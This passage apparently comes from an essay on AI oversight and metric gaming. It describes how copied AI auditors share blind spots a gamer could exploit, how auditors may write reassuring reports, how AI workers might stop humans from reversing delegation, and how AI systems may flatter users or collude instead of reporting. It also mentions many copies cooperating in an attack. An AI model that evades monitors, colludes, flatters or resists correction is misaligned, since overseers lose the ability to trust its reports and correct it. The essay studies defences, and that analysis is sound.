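Institutions that all relied on the same credit ratings had this problem. Suppose three AI auditors are copies of one model, each misses 20% of violations, and half of each one's misses come from a blind spot they all share. All three miss those violations, which are 10% of the total. Each also misses one in nine of the remaining 90%, so together the three miss

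10% + 90% × (1/9)^3 ≈ 10.1%

The second and third auditors cut the misses from 20% to about 10%, rather than to the 0.8% expected if their errors were independent. Adding a hundred more auditors would hardly reduce the misses further. A capable gamer would concentrate on the auditors' shared blind spot, and they might then miss nearly everything.

Overseers can use AI auditors from different developers, though these are often trained on similar data and so may share blind spots. Overseers can also plant known violations and count how many the auditors find, much as Gujarat's engineers repeated a share of the pollution readings. This tests the auditors only on the kinds of violation that overseers think to plant.

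An auditor also needs reasons to report what it finds. Christiano argues that automated overseers trained by trial and error face the same pressures as the systems they oversee. An auditor scored on how satisfied its reviewers are might learn to write reassuring reports, as rating agencies did for the banks that paid them.

### Can correction keep up?

The bank in New England took about a year to abandon its bonus scheme, which was quick by human standards. According to Gibbs, Christiano described a scenario in which AI goes from fairly moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. If the harm from a gamed metric doubled every month, it would reach about five times its initial size before a correction at ten weeks, and 4,096 times before a correction at one year. Few harms could grow that fast for a year, but the example shows that a delay that was once tolerable might become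 disastrous.

AI auditors could find problems sooner, but officials in Medicare and New York knew about the gaming for years before they did much about it. Faster auditing doesn't remove opposition from people who benefit from the numbers, or an overseer's own reasons not to act.

Agreeing in advance on limits that automatically halt a system would help more, because people would argue about them before anyone depended on the outcome. Christiano wants developers to go further and slow down now, until they have built the means to slow down later. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he warned that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they would have no other way to get it done, and the AI workers could stop them from reversing the decision.

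### Rivalry or collusion between AI systems

Even if no human overseer can match an advanced AI system, another AI system might. Insurers funded crash tests because they paid for injuries, and an AI system working for a company's rivals or customers might look just as hard for gaming. This form of countervailing power seems the most likely to grow with AI's abilities.

Competition doesn't guarantee that gaming stays bounded. Rating agencies competed by becoming more lenient, and Medicare insurers competed for members partly by recording more diagnoses. In both cases the rivals were competing on the metric, so rivalry made the gaming worse. AI systems that compete for their users' approval could similarly push one another toward flattery. Rivalry restrains gaming when one side gains from exposing the other and a third party can check the accusation.

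Rivals can also collude. Copies of one model share their training and perhaps their goals, and hundreds of them cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. Systems from different developers have less in common, but they might still gain more by cooperating with each other than by reporting to people.

The European Commission's policy of rewarding the first cartel member to confess could work on AI systems, but only if the systems wanted something people could offer and trusted people to deliver it. The property and contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would make such a promise easier to believe. People would also need to verify the confession, since otherwise a system could collect the reward by accusing an honest rival.
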